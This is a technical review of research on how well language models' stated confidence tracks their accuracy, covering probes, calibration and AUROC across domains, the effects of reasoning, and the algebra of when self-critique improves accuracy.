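The first-order account predicts that a language model's stated confidence will largely follow token probability, but in Gemma it didn't. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average and the minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in ratings, and the line-break activation explained a further 38%. Interfering with the token just before the answer, whose activation produces the answer's first word, didn't change the rating. Kumaran and colleagues take these results as evidence for a second-order process.

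But a second-order rating isn't necessarily a better one. On the same trivia questions, average token log-probability had an AUROC of 0.75, slightly above the 0.71 for stated confidence. The additional 38% is variance in the ratings, and some of it could come from things barely related to correctness, such as how familiar a name looks. People's second-order judgements also tend to inflate confidence in an option once they have chosen it, and Kumaran's group has reported a similar bias in language models.

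### Internal accuracy information and stated confidence

A model may also contain information about its chance of success that its ratings don't reflect. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for such information in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

Each model attempted every question 50 times. A *linear probe*, a set of weights that turns an activation into a prediction, was then trained to estimate the share of correct attempts from the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the base version of Qwen, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe learned to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem.

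Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine of the angle between the two directions measures how similar they are:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_{\text{acc}} \cdot w_{\text{conf}}}{\lVert w_{\text{acc}}\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{conf}}\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. Miao and Ungar plot the comparison for Qwen's base model, where the cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They report the same finding in all three model families, and conclude that these models give poor ratings because they fail to read out information they already contain.

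The low cosine alone is weak evidence for that conclusion, because activations have thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are usually close to perpendicular, and quite different sets of weights can predict equally well. A deletion test is more convincing. When Miao and Ungar removed ten directions that predicted accuracy from the activations, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. When they removed ten confidence directions instead, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%.

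Even so, the two signals are weakly connected. The most strongly correlated combinations of accuracy and confidence directions reached a correlation of 0.40 in one layer. A simpler comparison, between the average activations for high and low values of each quantity, gave a cosine of up to 0.26.

Miao and Ungar's results are compatible with the findings on Gemma because the two experiments concern different judgements. Gemma rated a finished answer, and its stored signal drew on the tokens of that answer. In Miao and Ungar's main comparison, the model forecast its success on a problem before attempting it. Miao and Ungar also tested only small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

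Miao and Ungar also claim that reasoning "contaminates" confidence. When they asked for a rating and a solution in the same response, the cosine from the simpler comparison fell as low as −0.63. But they asked for the rating first and took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning. The request for a solution may have changed the activations, but the result doesn't show how reasoning affects a rating that follows it.

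### The model's own knowledge or general difficulty

Information that predicts a model's accuracy may not be specific to that model. Nearly every model will struggle with a question about an obscure medieval treaty, and any of them could predict failure from how obscure the question looks. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe may detect only this general difficulty, since they did not check whether the probe predicted one model's successes better than another's.

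Moran and Whiting (2026) tested this distinction in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They use "individuated" metacognition to mean a model's ability to judge its own capability on a particular question, without attempting it, beyond what a signal shared with other models explains. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. The questions covered general knowledge, law, maths and scientific programming, and the models could say only yes or no.

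The test compares pairs of models on questions where one says yes and the other says no. If both models know their own abilities, the one that says yes should tend to do better on those questions. But if both use the same sense of difficulty and one just says yes more readily, their disagreements will have little to do with which model succeeds on which question. Moran and Whiting measured the relationship with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is positive when the more confident model tends to do better and zero when there is no relationship.

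The average τ was 0.037 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad maths. Both values were tiny, though statistically distinguishable from chance. Part of this effect can arise without any knowledge of particular questions, because τ will be positive if a weak model outputs "no" more often than a strong one. When the comparison included only models of similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on every benchmark but one.

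The exception was a set of competition maths problems, with an average τ of 0.072. There the signal came from pairs in which one model had special training in step-by-step reasoning and the other didn't. The reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as metacognition, which is reasonable given their definition, but someone who only wants a useful rating has less reason to exclude it.

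One study tested whether a model's self-assessment predicted its own results better than a group opinion did. For seven combinations of model and benchmark, the researchers asked one model the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used its share of yes answers as a confidence value. The average verdict of all the models predicted the results better in six of the seven. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.622 for its own verdicts and 0.750 for the group's.

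This is good evidence that yes-or-no forecasts contain little model-specific knowledge. The forecasts can still be useful, because a shared sense of difficulty can separate many right answers from wrong ones. The yes-or-no format may also hide some self-knowledge, since a model that is 60% sure and one that is 95% sure can both say yes and count as tied. Most importantly for self-critique, the models were not judging finished answers, and a model that is bad at forecasting its mistakes could still recognise one when it reads it.

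The evidence on finished answers is mixed. Gemma's ratings depended heavily on the answer tokens and collapsed when the researchers made those tokens uninformative. Kim and Kang's models likewise rated unrelated answers low, but barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. Both results could be explained if the model checks whether an answer is of the right general kind and otherwise relies mostly on how hard the question seems. Nobody has yet tested that explanation directly by combining these methods in one model.

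### What longer reasoning does to the rating

The ratings discussed so far came after little or no reasoning. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied how much DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open reasoning model, reasoned before answering 270 questions. They cut off its reasoning at a fixed number of tokens, and if the model stopped earlier, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The model then gave its answer and a confidence percentage.

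| Questions | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, 200 tokens | AUROC, no reasoning | AUROC, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 51% | 53% | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Maths | 27% | 56% | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| All | 39% | 55% | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The factual questions are the most informative because accuracy on them hardly changed, while the model got better at telling which of its answers were right. Across all questions, with up to 500 tokens of reasoning, its confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

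Podolak and Verma's explanation is that reasoning brings competing answers into the text. A model that considers Cambridge, then London, then Cambridge again as Charles Babbage's birthplace has written out evidence of its uncertainty, which the rating can summarise. In support, they report that a separate model given only the reasoning text could produce very similar ratings. Sampling several answers can also expose the alternatives. Sampling ten short answers and measuring how much they varied in meaning reached an AUROC of 0.88, using about as many tokens as the 200-token condition.

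They go further and suggest that the model has no hidden confidence to report until it has explored the alternatives. The near-chance AUROC without reasoning doesn't establish that, since a model can contain useful information and fail to express it. Gemma also reached an AUROC of 0.71 on trivia without reasoning. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, Kumaran and colleagues found that information about the eventual rating built up during reasoning and was also present at the line break after it. Longer reasoning may therefore give the model better information from which to form this stored signal.

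*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. According to Moran and Whiting, it found that how good reasoning models' confidence ratings are depends on the reasoning they do beforehand, and presents this as a strength of such models.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, both from early 2025, at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. On average, more reasoning improved accuracy and ECE. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. If these are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence rose by about 5 points, less than their accuracy did.

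On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE worsened by a larger amount. Mei and colleagues then looked at questions that the models answered wrongly at every reasoning level. Accuracy on these is zero by construction, so ECE equals the model's average confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from the low to the high reasoning setting.

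These results conflict less than they appear to, because Podolak and Verma measured discrimination, while Mei and colleagues measured calibration. If reasoning raises a model's confidence from 80% to 85% on wrong answers and from 85% to 97% on right ones, the model becomes more overconfident about its errors, but the gap between its confidence in right and wrong answers widens from 5 to 12 points. Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether the ranking of answers got worse.

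The findings on wrong answers are harder to reconcile, since confidence in them fell in one study and rose in the other. But Podolak and Verma started from no reasoning, while Mei and colleagues' lowest setting already included some. The word "Wait" may also push a model to reconsider, whereas a larger budget lets it keep arguing for its first idea. Mei and colleagues also selected only questions that stayed wrong at every level of reasoning, which left out the errors that longer reasoning had fixed. A direct test would need to run the same models on the same questions and report both measures. Until then, the safest reading is that a little reasoning before a rating can help a lot, and that further reasoning can make a model more confident in an error it never discovers.

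### Asking the model to inspect its reasoning

Mei and colleagues also tested what they call introspection. They gave a model's reasoning and answer to a fresh session, which produced a new confidence rating without changing the answer. The first of three prompts was neutral, the second asked the model to find flaws in the reasoning, and the third did the same but left out the original rating.

In one example, a model guessed a date from an artist's biography and answered 1961 with 75% confidence. In the second session, the reasoning was judged to rely on inexact guesses, and the confidence was cut to 20%. The correct year was 1969.

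Averaged over three models and three difficult question sets, the neutral prompt slightly raised expected calibration error (ECE), while both flaw-finding prompts lowered it. By model, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which became more confident after inspecting its own reasoning. The share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

Even when ECE improves, the model may not have found any real mistakes. A prompt that tells a model to look for flaws may lower its confidence in every answer, which reduces ECE if the model was overconfident. This is consistent with the result on StrategyQA, where the models were right more often and the flaw-finding prompt without the original rating made ECE worse. If such a prompt lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike, a system that revises its low-rated answers will revise more of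 both and be no better at picking out the wrong ones.

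## How confidence quality differs between domains

An average over all subjects can hide large differences in how well a model's confidence ratings track correctness. The main evidence comes from Cacioli's *Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, which used 1,500 questions in six subject groups from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects. The prompt called for an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, with no cue to reason first.

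### The ordering in the Atlas

The results are AUROC values, so they describe discrimination and not calibration.

| Subject group | Mean AUROC | Models with their highest AUROC here | Models with their lowest AUROC here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
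| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

The applied group includes law, medicine and accounting, and formal reasoning includes mathematics.

Only the two ends of this ordering are reliable. Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times. The applied group ranked first every time, and formal reasoning and natural science each ranked in the bottom two in more than 90% of the resamples. After a correction for testing 15 pairs of groups, the applied group still beat every other group except factual recall, and no other difference was statistically significant.

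Individual models follow the ordering only loosely. Formal reasoning or natural science was in the bottom two for 27 of the 33 models, but random rankings would produce that for about 20. The evidence is stronger for the applied group, which was in the top two for 21 models, compared with 11 expected by chance.

AUROC also varied far more between models than between subjects. Overall AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Someone deciding whether to trust a confidence rating should therefore give more weight to which model produced it than to the question's subject group.

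In the Atlas, models' confidence ratings did not generally separate right answers from wrong ones better in subjects where the models were more accurate. Within individual models, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated across the six subject groups, with a correlation of 0.01. Average accuracy ranged from 82.8% in the applied group to 92.2% in the humanities.

### Why single-model profiles are unreliable

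Gemini 2.5 Pro is Cacioli's main example of how an overall score can hide differences between domains. Its AUROC was 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science.

The science figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.470 to 0.497, which is suspiciously narrow for a group with seven errors. An interval like that would arise if all seven errors had the same high rating as nearly all of the 164 right answers, and about five right answers had lower ratings. Every error in every resample would then have that same high rating, so the interval would not reflect the chance of another error getting a low one. If just one of the seven had been rated below every right answer, AUROC would have been about 0.56, which is still far below 0.889 but outside the interval. The estimate is therefore less precise than the interval suggests. The run was also incomplete, at 981 questions,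 and Cacioli singled out this model because it had the widest spread of all 33.

The same narrow interval distorts one of his robustness checks. When he weighted each result by its precision, the average for natural science fell to 0.534. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result alone accounts for nearly half the weight in that average, going by the published intervals. A better check is to leave out the imprecise results and weight the rest equally. Formal reasoning and natural science still had the lowest averages, at 0.586 and 0.623, against 0.754 for the applied group.

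GPT-5.4 is a more reliable example of a model whose confidence ratings work better in some domains than others. It completed all 1,500 questions and made 29 errors on applied questions and 41 on formal ones. Its AUROC was 0.818 on applied questions and 0.539 on formal ones, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. Using a confidence cutoff to decide which answers to revise would be useful on its applied questions but close to useless on its formal ones.

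Most profiles are much less certain. Cacioli tested their stability by randomly splitting each model's questions into halves and correlating its six AUROC values in one half with those in the other. The median correlation was about 0.16, so results from one half are of very little use for predicting a model's strong and weak groups in the other. The models' overall AUROC was far more stable, with a correlation of 0.87 between halves.

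A repeat run of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, shows the same problem. Three months after the first run, the model got the same result, right or wrong, on 98.5% of the questions. But its AUROC on natural science rose from 0.555 to 0.709, because the two estimates were based on only three and four errors.

The groups are also questionable. Across models, the AUROC values of two subjects in the same group correlated no more strongly than those of two subjects in different groups. If rating answers in natural science were a single skill, models that did it well in biology would tend to do it well in physics too. When Cacioli ranked 47 individual subjects, the natural sciences had an average rank of 21.1, close to 19.6 for the applied subjects, and formal reasoning trailed at 28.8. Applied subjects did not rank significantly higher than the other two sets combined. The ordering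 may therefore depend partly on which subjects are grouped together.

Confidence quality may also depend on how the researcher asks for confidence. Twenty of the models had also taken a different test, in which they chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Their AUROC on that test had no correlation with their AUROC in the Atlas. DeepSeek-R1 had a respectable AUROC of 0.769 in the Atlas, but it withdrew 95% of its correct answers on the other test. The tests differed in both questions and format, so it isn't clear which caused the mismatch.

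### Trivia questions

Cacioli's study of four small open models on trivia questions also found that confidence tracked correctness weakly in science. The study measured confidence by average token log-probability, whereas the Atlas used stated ratings. It also reported normalised mutual information, which is not on the same scale as the Atlas's AUROC.

| Topic | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B base | Gemma 2 9B |
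|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture and entertainment | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |
| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |

Science and technology came last for all four models. This agrees with the Atlas, which is encouraging because the two studies used different models, questions and confidence values. But the margin was tiny for Gemma, at 0.079 against 0.084 for geography, and small for the base version of Llama. All four models answered the same 634 science questions, so any peculiarity of those questions would affect all of them.

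The results at the top of the table, for pop culture and sports, are less certain because the paper doesn't say how many questions each topic had. Its counts for the other four topics, plus 1,284 unclassified questions, already add up to all 5,000, so the pop culture and sports questions must come from the unclassified ones.

### Models that reason before rating

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) got different results with reasoning models in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They tested three open models on 17 tasks, most of them subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They let the models reason at length before giving an answer and a confidence rating. They also ran each question ten times to measure agreement among answers, and scored each measure by AUROC.

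| AUROC | Mathematics | Science and technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over eight runs | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement among eight runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence and agreement combined, two runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

The averages in the second row use only the runs that gave the most common answer. The combined score is the mean of stated confidence and agreement. It did better with two runs than either signal alone did with eight, which suggests that the two signals detect partly different errors.

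Del and colleagues conclude that confidence is most informative in mathematics. This holds for the combined score and for stated confidence averaged over five or more runs, but with a single run, confidence was more informative in the science and technical subjects. The mathematics average was lowered by a set of 60 competition problems, where AUROC was 0.664 with a standard error of about 0.08. In a separate comparison of six ways of asking for a rating, the technical subjects ranked first in all six, while mathematics ranked below the humanities in three.

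The individual subjects vary more than the three averages do. In a single run, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.792 in both business and engineering, 0.787 on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, 0.780 in chemistry, 0.636 in history, and 0.574 in law. The study classifies business as one of the humanities, so its humanities group includes one of the best subjects as well as the worst.

This ordering is nearly the reverse of the Atlas's. Law is in the Atlas's best group but has the worst result here, while mathematics and chemistry do well here but are in the Atlas's two worst groups. The studies used different questions, mostly different models, and different amounts of reasoning, any of which could contribute to the disagreement. So the Atlas ordering can't be a general rule for which subjects have trustworthy ratings. In their survey, Liu and colleagues list as an open question whether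 a model's ability to monitor itself is a general skill or specific to each task.

Averaging stated confidence over eight runs raised its AUROC only from 0.574 to 0.594 in law, compared with a rise from 0.687 to 0.775 on grade-school maths problems. Agreement among the eight runs' answers had an AUROC of 0.668 in law, so it was a better guide to correctness there than the ratings.

### A medical example

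Medicine is in the Atlas's best group, and a small study from August 2026 also found good discrimination there. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 fictional case descriptions and asked GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, whether each patient probably had Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. Each case appeared in three prompt versions, making 135 trials. In 108 of them, the evidence favoured one diagnosis, so answers could be scored as right or wrong.

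The model was right in 93.5% of those trials, but its average confidence was 78.4%, so it was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.151. Its AUROC was good, at 0.876, though that estimate depends on only seven errors.

Five of the seven errors occurred in one type of case, where moderate evidence for Alzheimer's competed with signs of depression. The model was right in four of nine trials of this type, but its average confidence was 72.8%. So although it was underconfident on average across all cases, it was badly overconfident in these. Even here, its ratings were about six points higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

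Confidence ratings fell by about five points when Nazzal left out useful information, such as a relative's account of the patient, but barely changed when the evidence pointed both ways. A doctor would presumably want a lower rating in both situations.

Nazzal then ran the same cases on other models. AUROC was 0.919 for GPT-5 but only 0.644 for GPT-5 nano. GPT-5.5 got every answer right, so its AUROC was undefined, but its average confidence was only 78.6%.

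This is thin evidence about medicine as a whole, because the nine troublesome trials come from three invented patients, each shown three times. An answer counted as right if it agreed with the weights Nazzal assigned to each symptom, not with a confirmed diagnosis. Still, the result shows that difficulty within a subject can matter more than the subject itself, since the same model was right every time on the strong cases.

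### Frontier models on very hard questions

The best-known calibration figures for leading models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in dozens of subjects. The organisers selected questions that leading models at the time got wrong. They measure calibration with a variant of ECE, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives these results from Scale AI, one of the organisers, as of 1 May 2026.

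| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 87% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77 | 82% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 84% |

The last column adds calibration error to accuracy. This gives an upper limit on a model's average confidence, which can't exceed its accuracy by more than the calibration error. Models usually give ratings near the top of the scale, so their true averages are probably not far below these limits. If so, models that were right 4% of the time gave fairly similar ratings to models that were right 46% of the time. The stronger models have lower calibration errors mostly because they get more answers right.

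Progress at OpenAI fits this reading. In an earlier version of the article, with figures from February, GPT-5 Pro had an accuracy of 31.6% and a calibration error of 49. GPT-5.4 Pro's accuracy is about 13 points higher and its error 11 points lower, roughly what we would expect if accuracy improved and the confidence ratings stayed the same. But GPT-5.4 Pro seems more cautious than Gemini 3.1 Pro, since its calibration error is 13 points lower at a similar accuracy.

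Newer models answer more of these questions correctly. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks, reports an accuracy of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5. Higher accuracy should reduce their calibration errors even if their confidence ratings are no lower than before.

Some of the apparent overconfidence comes from mistakes in the benchmark. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers and retested the models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 48.2%, and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the questions that needed revision, its calibration error fell from 74 to 45. These errors are still high after the corrections, so benchmark mistakes explain only a small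 part of the overconfidence.

Models lower their confidence ratings somewhat on harder material. Scale AI found in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning models were less confident on Humanity's Last Exam than on grade-school maths, but their confidence fell much less than their accuracy did.

None of these figures measures discrimination. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) gives an extreme example of how calibration and discrimination can differ. A model estimated its probability of solving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it solved only nine conjectures (10.3%), and its ECE was 0.513. Its AUROC was still 0.714. It solved 4.8% of the 42 problems it rated in the fifties and 37.5% of the eight it rated in the eighties. With only nine successes the AUROC is imprecise, but the ratings would have helped a mathematician choose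 which problems to give the model first.

The same model can also be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which tested whether models could tell real portraits from artificial ones, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, while some models from a month earlier were overconfident by almost 30 points. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all of its answers between 90 and 100, and the models tested were right far less often than such ratings imply. The 0.1-point gap is an average and could hide larger errors in both directions, but the contrast suggests that a model's calibration on one task doesn't reliably predict its calibration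 on another.

### Better monitoring or fewer confident errors

Higher accuracy can improve a model's AUROC as well as its calibration, even if the way it rates its answers doesn't improve. Suppose a model gives 90 right answers, all rated 95%, and ten wrong ones, of which five are rated 60% and five 100%. Its AUROC is 0.5. If a newer version corrects four of the five errors rated 100% but keeps the same rating for each question, its AUROC is about 0.84.

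Cacioli compared pairs of models on the same questions to tell whether the newer model had removed confident errors or was monitoring itself better. He took the questions that the older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70, then measured the share that the newer model answered correctly and the change in confidence on those it still got wrong. If the share is large and confidence barely changes, the newer model has mostly removed confident errors. If its confidence falls on the remaining errors, it may be monitoring itself better.

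| Older and newer model | Questions | Now correct | Change in confidence on those still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 | 160 | 37.5% | −2.0 points |

Overall AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 to 0.771 for Gemma 4. Judging by the table, this seems to have come mainly from removing errors. Gemma 4 also got 32 questions wrong that Gemma 3 had got right, and its confidence in those answers still averaged 90.8. Between Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798, and confidence in the remaining errors fell from 89.1 to 81.2. Cacioli interprets this as better monitoring.

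However, Opus 4.5's confidence also fell on the questions it now answered correctly, from 85.7 to 77.9. On this set of difficult questions, it was more confident in its remaining errors than in its corrections. Its confidence ratings seem to have become better at separating hard questions from easy ones, which raises AUROC over the whole test, where most questions are easy. But there is no sign here that they became better at separating right answers from wrong ones among hard questions. That second ability matters more for self-critique when most of the answers under review are to hard questions.

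### Possible reasons for the differences

Cacioli suggests that applied questions tend to require specific knowledge, and that a model's internal state may differ clearly depending on whether it has it. On a formal problem, each step can look reasonable and still lead to a wrong answer. He presents this as a hypothesis because the Atlas doesn't examine the models' internal states.

One part of the hypothesis is that ratings work better when a model can recognise an answer than when it has to compute one. This could also explain why the results of the reasoning-model study conflict with those of the Atlas. A model that works through a calculation before rating its answer has steps it can check, so calculation may no longer be a disadvantage. Business, engineering and chemistry all had high AUROC values in that study, and they involve much more calculation than law or history.

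Other results fit this explanation less well. In Podolak and Verma's experiment, reasoning improved AUROC slightly more on factual questions than on maths. In the Atlas, DeepSeek-R1 had a lower AUROC on formal questions than on applied ones (0.745 against 0.843), though it made only 13 errors on the formal questions, so that figure is uncertain. The explanation is plausible but unproven. To test it directly, researchers could give the same models the same questions with and without reasoning and compare the change in AUROC across subjects.

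*Plausible wrong options* affect ratings, as Kim and Kang's experiments showed. But they could explain the Atlas ordering only if formal and scientific questions had more tempting wrong options than applied questions, and the Atlas did not measure how tempting the options were. Researchers could test the idea by keeping the questions fixed and replacing their wrong options with more or less plausible ones.

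A *shared misconception* could be more harmful, because it gives a model a reason to be confident in the wrong answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models judged an author's age from a piece of writing. Several treated writing style as evidence of age, including on an item designed to make that cue misleading. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. The models that made this mistake most severely reported confidence between 73% and 88%. This small case study shows that a misleading cue can make models more confident when they are wrong than when they are right, but not that such cues are more common in science than in law. The signs of depression in Nazzal's Alzheimer cases may have acted as a similar cue, though his experiment can't establish that.

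The rarity of some facts in training data might explain the trivia results, if models have read more about films and athletes than about science. Neither of Cacioli's studies measured how often the relevant facts appear in training data. A simple version of this explanation is also doubtful because law had the lowest AUROC among the 17 tasks, even though there is plenty of legal text online. Del and colleagues suggest a similar reason for their mathematics results, that reasoning models get much of their training on maths problems with checkable answers. They acknowledge that their experiment did not isolate the effect of training.

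Another possible explanation is that the answer keys for some subjects contain more mistakes. Suppose a model answers 250 natural science questions and makes eight real errors, with an AUROC of 0.85, and the answer key wrongly marks five more of its answers as errors. The model will probably be about as confident in those five as in its other right answers, so they contribute about 0.5 each. The measured AUROC is then (8 × 0.85 + 5 × 0.5)/13, or about 0.72. Those five bad labels would lower the AUROC by more than the gap between the best and worst groups in the Atlas. The corrections to Humanity's Last Exam show that answer keys can contain enough mistakes to change measured calibration considerably. Checking the labels of the few questions that many strong models are marked wrong on would be a quick way to find out whether label errors have affected the Atlas ordering.

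## The condition under which a critique pass raises accuracy

Differences between domains in how well confidence tracks correctness matter for self-critique only if they change how many wrong answers the model corrects or how many right answers it makes wrong. Critique raises accuracy when the corrections outnumber the new errors, and simple algebra shows when that happens.

### Revising every answer

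Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and then reviews all 100 answers. It corrects 30% of its wrong answers and changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. It gains nine right answers and loses seven, so its accuracy rises to 72%. A stronger model that starts with 90 right answers and has the same two rates gains three and loses nine, so its accuracy falls to 84%.

In general, let a be first-answer accuracy, r the repair rate (the share of wrong answers that revision makes right) and d the damage rate (the share of right answers that revision makes wrong). The change in accuracy is

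$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,d$$

Revision helps when (1 − a)r exceeds ad. Adding ar to both sides gives r > a(r + d), so the condition is

$$a < \frac{r}{r+d}$$

With r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the break-even accuracy is 75%, which lies between the two models.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the same condition as a minimum repair rate of d × a/(1 − a). The multiplier a/(1 − a) is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, if the damage rate is above 1/19 (about 5.3%), accuracy can't rise even if the model repairs every error. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that this matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

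The effect appears in measurements from *Confidence v.s. Critique*, where Yang and colleagues had models answer grade-school maths problems and then asked them each question again. The break-even column below is calculated from their rates.

| | First-answer accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84% | +7.1 |
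| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 33.8% | 4.4% | 88% | +2.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88% | −1.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo changed the smallest share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it was the only one of the three models to lose accuracy, because its initial accuracy was above its break-even point. Llama 3 changed the largest share of its right answers to wrong ones and gained the most accuracy.

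The formula is an accounting identity, so it always holds for the answers used to calculate the rates. It is less reliable for predicting results on new questions, because the rates vary. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) measured them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a method in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions. The results imply a break-even accuracy of about 80% on graduate-level science questions and 89% on factual questions that require combining several sources.

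The prompt also changes these rates. When Yang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to look for errors instead of giving it a neutral prompt, its average repair rate over three tasks rose from 29% to 49%, but its damage rate rose from 9% to 32%. On these averages, the critical prompt gives higher accuracy than the neutral one only if first-answer accuracy is below about 46%.

The repair rate may also fall as models improve. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and a Claude model repaired their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of the stronger DeepSeek model. The paper attributes this to strong models making deeper errors, which are harder to fix. If so, a better model has fewer errors to repair and repairs a smaller share of them.

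Accuracy before and after revision isn't enough to work out how often a model spoils right answers and how often it repairs wrong ones. Reitich illustrates this with a result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. GPT-4 could have repaired none of its nine errors and spoiled 8 right answers, repaired all nine and spoiled 17, or fallen anywhere in between.

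### Finding errors and knowing the answers

The repair rate depends on two abilities, since the model has to change a wrong answer and also find the right one. Let m_w be the share of wrong answers that the model changes, m_c the share of right answers that it changes, and s the share of its changes to wrong answers that succeed. If a question has only one right answer, every change to a right answer spoils it. Then d = m_c and r = m_w·s, which gives

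$$\Delta = (1-a)\,m_w\,s - a\,m_c$$

Discrimination affects m_w and m_c, because a model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones will mostly change the wrong ones. Knowledge of the right answer affects s.

Suppose the model can't discriminate between its right and wrong answers, and changes the same share m of each. Accuracy then changes by m[(1 − a)s − a], which is positive only if a is below s/(1 + s). Even if every attempted repair succeeds, a must be below 50%. If 30% succeed, close to the rate for Gemma's trivia answers, a must be below 23%. So on questions with one right answer, a model that is usually right can't gain from critique unless it changes a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

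That is stricter than the claim about confidence ratings, because m_w and m_c describe what the model does during the critique. While critiquing, the model may catch errors without relying on its ratings, as with the SAT puzzles. AUROC for stated confidence predicts the value of critique only to the extent that the ratings and the critique depend on the same judgement.

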